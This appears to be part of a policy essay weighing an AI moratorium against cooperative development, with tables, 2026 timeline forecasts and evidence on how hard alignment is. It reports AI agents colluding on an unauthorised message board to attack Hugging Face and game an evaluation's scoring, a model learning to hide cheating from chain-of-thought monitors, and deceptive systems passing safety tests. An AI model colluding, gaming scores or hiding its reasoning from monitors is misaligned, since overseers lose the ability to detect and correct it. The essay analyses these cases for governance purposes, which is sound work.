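If there is a 50% chance that alignment is hard, the attempt is worthwhile when its chance of success is above 25%. If there is only a 10% chance that alignment is hard, the chance of success has to be above about 63%. Each of the other columns in the table changes one value.

| Chance that alignment is hard | Success rate needed | If failure costs 0.3 | If a successful moratorium is worth 0.8 |
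|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 63% | 83% | Never worthwhile |
| 25% | 40% | 67% | 67% |
| 50% | 25% | 50% | 33% |
| 90% | 16% | 36% | 19% |

In the basic case, even a 10% chance that alignment is hard makes a working moratorium better than cooperative development. But at that risk, attempting a moratorium would be a mistake if the attempt had even odds of success. The last column assumes that a moratorium does some harm even when it works, because it delays cures or might become permanent. In that case, it is not worth attempting until the chance of hard alignment is above about 17%.

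The calculation treats failure as equally harmful whether alignment is easy or hard, although the author's objection applies when alignment is feasible. If alignment is hard enough, careful developers couldn't have used their lead to build trustworthy defences. Suppose failure causes a loss of 0.1 if alignment is easy and no loss if it is hard. The required success rate then falls from 25% to about 14% if the chance of hard alignment is 50%, but only from 63% to 60% if that chance is 10%.

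A moratorium campaign that never produces a treaty might waste little more than its organizers' time, but a treaty that binds only careful developers could do far more harm. Advocates can reduce this danger by insisting that no limit takes effect until inspectors can check every major developer.

Readers also disagreed about what would count as success. One reader thought that AI chips would be harder to control than pseudoephedrine, a cold remedy that people turn into methamphetamine, but that similar methods would work. Another replied that some pseudoephedrine always gets past the controls, and that a single AI-assisted bioweapon could kill most of humanity. Imperfect controls might be good enough against superintelligence while it takes a multi-billion-dollar project to build, but they would do little against the misuse of models that people already have on their own computers. A moratorium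 that prevented loss of control but not engineered pandemics would be worth less than the 0.9 in the example.

In the same exchange, the reader thought strategic advantage required confidence about who would win as well as about alignment, and doubted that an American victory would be clearly better than a Chinese one. The author thought it would be, but his argument did not depend on it. Strategic advantage would also require alignment to be no worse than moderately difficult, and good evidence that an arms race was coming whatever anyone recommended. These conditions are much stricter than the table might suggest.

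### Which choices can be reversed

Martin and colleagues recommend cooperative development as the default partly because it is the easiest strategy for governments to change, which is valuable under uncertainty. Governments could turn it into a moratorium by gradually tightening limits on the most advanced models, or into strategic advantage by bringing companies under state control.

| From | To cooperative development | To strategic advantage | To a moratorium |
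|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative development | – | Possible | Fairly easy |
| Strategic advantage | Very difficult | – | Very difficult |
| Moratorium | Possible, with a risk of overhang | Seems infeasible | – |

A state that has been racing for years will find it hard to convince its rivals that it now wants to stop, even if its own scientists have found that alignment is nearly impossible. Members of a moratorium will at least have built the inspections and habits of cooperation that cooperative development would need. Martin and colleagues don't explain why a moratorium couldn't turn into strategic advantage, but a likely reason is that the halt would have reduced the leader's head start. A state could still leave the treaty and race, so a collapsed moratorium could bring all the dangers of strategic advantage without giving anyone a lead.

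Cooperative development also becomes less flexible over time, because every year adds chips, trained researchers and downloadable models that a later moratorium would have to deal with. A government that plans to start with cooperation and stop if necessary should therefore count its chips now, even if it never intends to restrict them.

Some measures are useful under more than one strategy. *Strategic Visions in AI Governance*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, describes nine broad approaches to help people find policies that would work under several of them. Better security for trained models is a plausible example. It preserves the lead that both cooperative development and strategic advantage need, and it would help a moratorium keep dangerous models from spreading. Better tests for dangerous capabilities would also help, because cooperative developers need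 them to decide what to release and negotiators need them to persuade sceptical governments that a halt is necessary.

### What should prompt a change

Martin and colleagues suggest preparing a moratorium that starts automatically when specific triggers occur. These triggers include AI that can copy itself and survive without help, AI that fully automates AI research, good evidence that AI can speed up weapons development, and the first human death caused by the deliberate action of a misaligned system.

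Setting such triggers in advance makes it harder for a developer to explain away bad news. But a trigger has to leave enough time to respond. If transformative AI is four years away and governments need three years to set up inspections, they can wait only one year for evidence before starting. Fully automated AI research may be too late as a trigger, because progress could speed up sharply as soon as it happened.

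Reassuring safety test results deserve less weight than alarming ones. Suppose an aligned system passes a test 95% of the time, and a misaligned one that tries to deceive its testers passes 80% of the time. If the system is equally likely to be either, a pass lowers the chance that it is misaligned from 50% to only about 46%, while a failure raises it to 80%. Any test that a deceptive system can usually pass has the same weakness. A government should therefore require much more evidence to relax its controls than to tighten them.

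All this assumes that if alignment is hard, visible accidents would show it. Martin and colleagues list this as an open question, since a capable system might behave well until it could no longer be stopped. A plan to cooperate until a warning came would then fail, and the argument for an early moratorium would be stronger.

### Evidence about timelines in 2026

The clearest evidence for short timelines comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. It measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a task takes a skilled person when the model has a 50% chance of completing it. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put the horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. It later corrected some recent values down by up to 20%. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), it put an early version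 of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and cautioned that its current tasks can't reliably measure anything longer.

Anthropic estimated in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that the horizon was doubling roughly every four months. At that rate, the horizon would grow from 16 hours in March 2026 to a month of full-time work (about 167 hours) in a little over a year, and to a working year (2,000 hours) by mid-2028. Even at the slower rate of doubling every seven months, it would reach a working year by about April 2030. Both dates fall within the short-timeline columns.

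But a long time horizon wouldn't show that AI could fully replace a remote worker, which is the milestone Martin and colleagues use. METR's tasks have clear instructions and easily scored results, while much office work depends on unclear goals and other people. The time horizon is also based on a 50% success rate, and an employee who failed half of all assignments would need close supervision. The trend is even weaker evidence about superintelligence, because matching people on long tasks doesn't show whether or when AI would greatly exceed them.

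Forecasts of when general AI will arrive fall in every column of the table. In July 2026, the forecasting site Metaculus estimated that "weakly general AI" would arrive in August 2028 and the first general AI system in October 2032. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute reported median dates for AGI of 2050 from its experts and 2047 from people with excellent forecasting records. Those dates assumed that AGI would arrive before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely. An expert who held both median views would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at half of that, or 40%.

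Part of the gap comes from definitions, because the institute asked about AI that outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, a much higher standard than "weakly general". It also found that its median expert seemed to be substantially underestimating progress on benchmarks. That is a good reason to move those dates somewhat earlier, but the experts could still be right that workplaces will change slowly.

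A single date leaves out most of this uncertainty. A government whose best guess is that transformative AI is ten years away may still see a one-in-four chance that it is less than five years away, and should prepare for both. It also has to keep revising its place in the table. Someone who in December 2024 expected transformative AI in mid-2031 had more than six years left. By late November 2026, the same forecast left less than five, which moves that person from the medium to the short column without any new evidence.

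### Evidence about alignment difficulty in 2026

The July attack on Hugging Face is the most striking evidence on the other question. METR investigated it and reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 OpenAI agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 joined the attack, and their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation's scoring worked.

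The incident counts against the easiest levels, at least as developers apply present techniques, because the agents worked together to do something their developer didn't intend. But OpenAI had set them to work on hacking as part of an evaluation, and better isolation might have stopped the attack without any progress in alignment. Pursuing a high score by forbidden means is also different from seeking power over people, although a much more capable system might find power useful for getting a high score. The incident is about as consistent with alignment needing better versions of existing methods as with it needing a completely new approach. A government therefore can't use it to tell whether it is in the moderate or the hard row, which is the distinction that matters most for a moratorium.

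People may also lose the ability to follow how AI systems reason. Many models work through a problem in ordinary words, known as a *chain of thought*, before they answer, and overseers can read those words for signs of cheating. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), OpenAI researchers led by Bowen Baker penalised a model for writing down its plans to cheat. The model learned to hide the plans and often went on cheating. Future models might also do more of their reasoning in internal numbers that nobody can read.

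If models' reasoning became less readable, developers would lose one of the easiest ways to catch a misaligned system. The system's goals wouldn't be worse, and researchers might use tools that examine a model's internal states instead. But developers would need those tools sooner, which in practice would push alignment towards the moderate levels of difficulty. Even readable reasoning offers limited protection, because a superintelligence could write an innocent explanation that no human would see through.

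If AI could do alignment research, a difficult alignment problem might take far less time to solve. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its Claude models led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind this figure, which covers AI research in general. If automation speeds up capabilities work as much as alignment work, safety researchers will work faster but have less time.

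Kirgis and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave AI agents the questions behind two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases can't support a general conclusion, and later models may do better. But they illustrate a serious problem for alignment, because someone has to recognise when a result is wrong. Researchers can check whether a program runs faster, but they have no comparable way to check a claim that a superintelligence will remain safe. If they rely on another AI to check it, they first need to know they can trust that AI.
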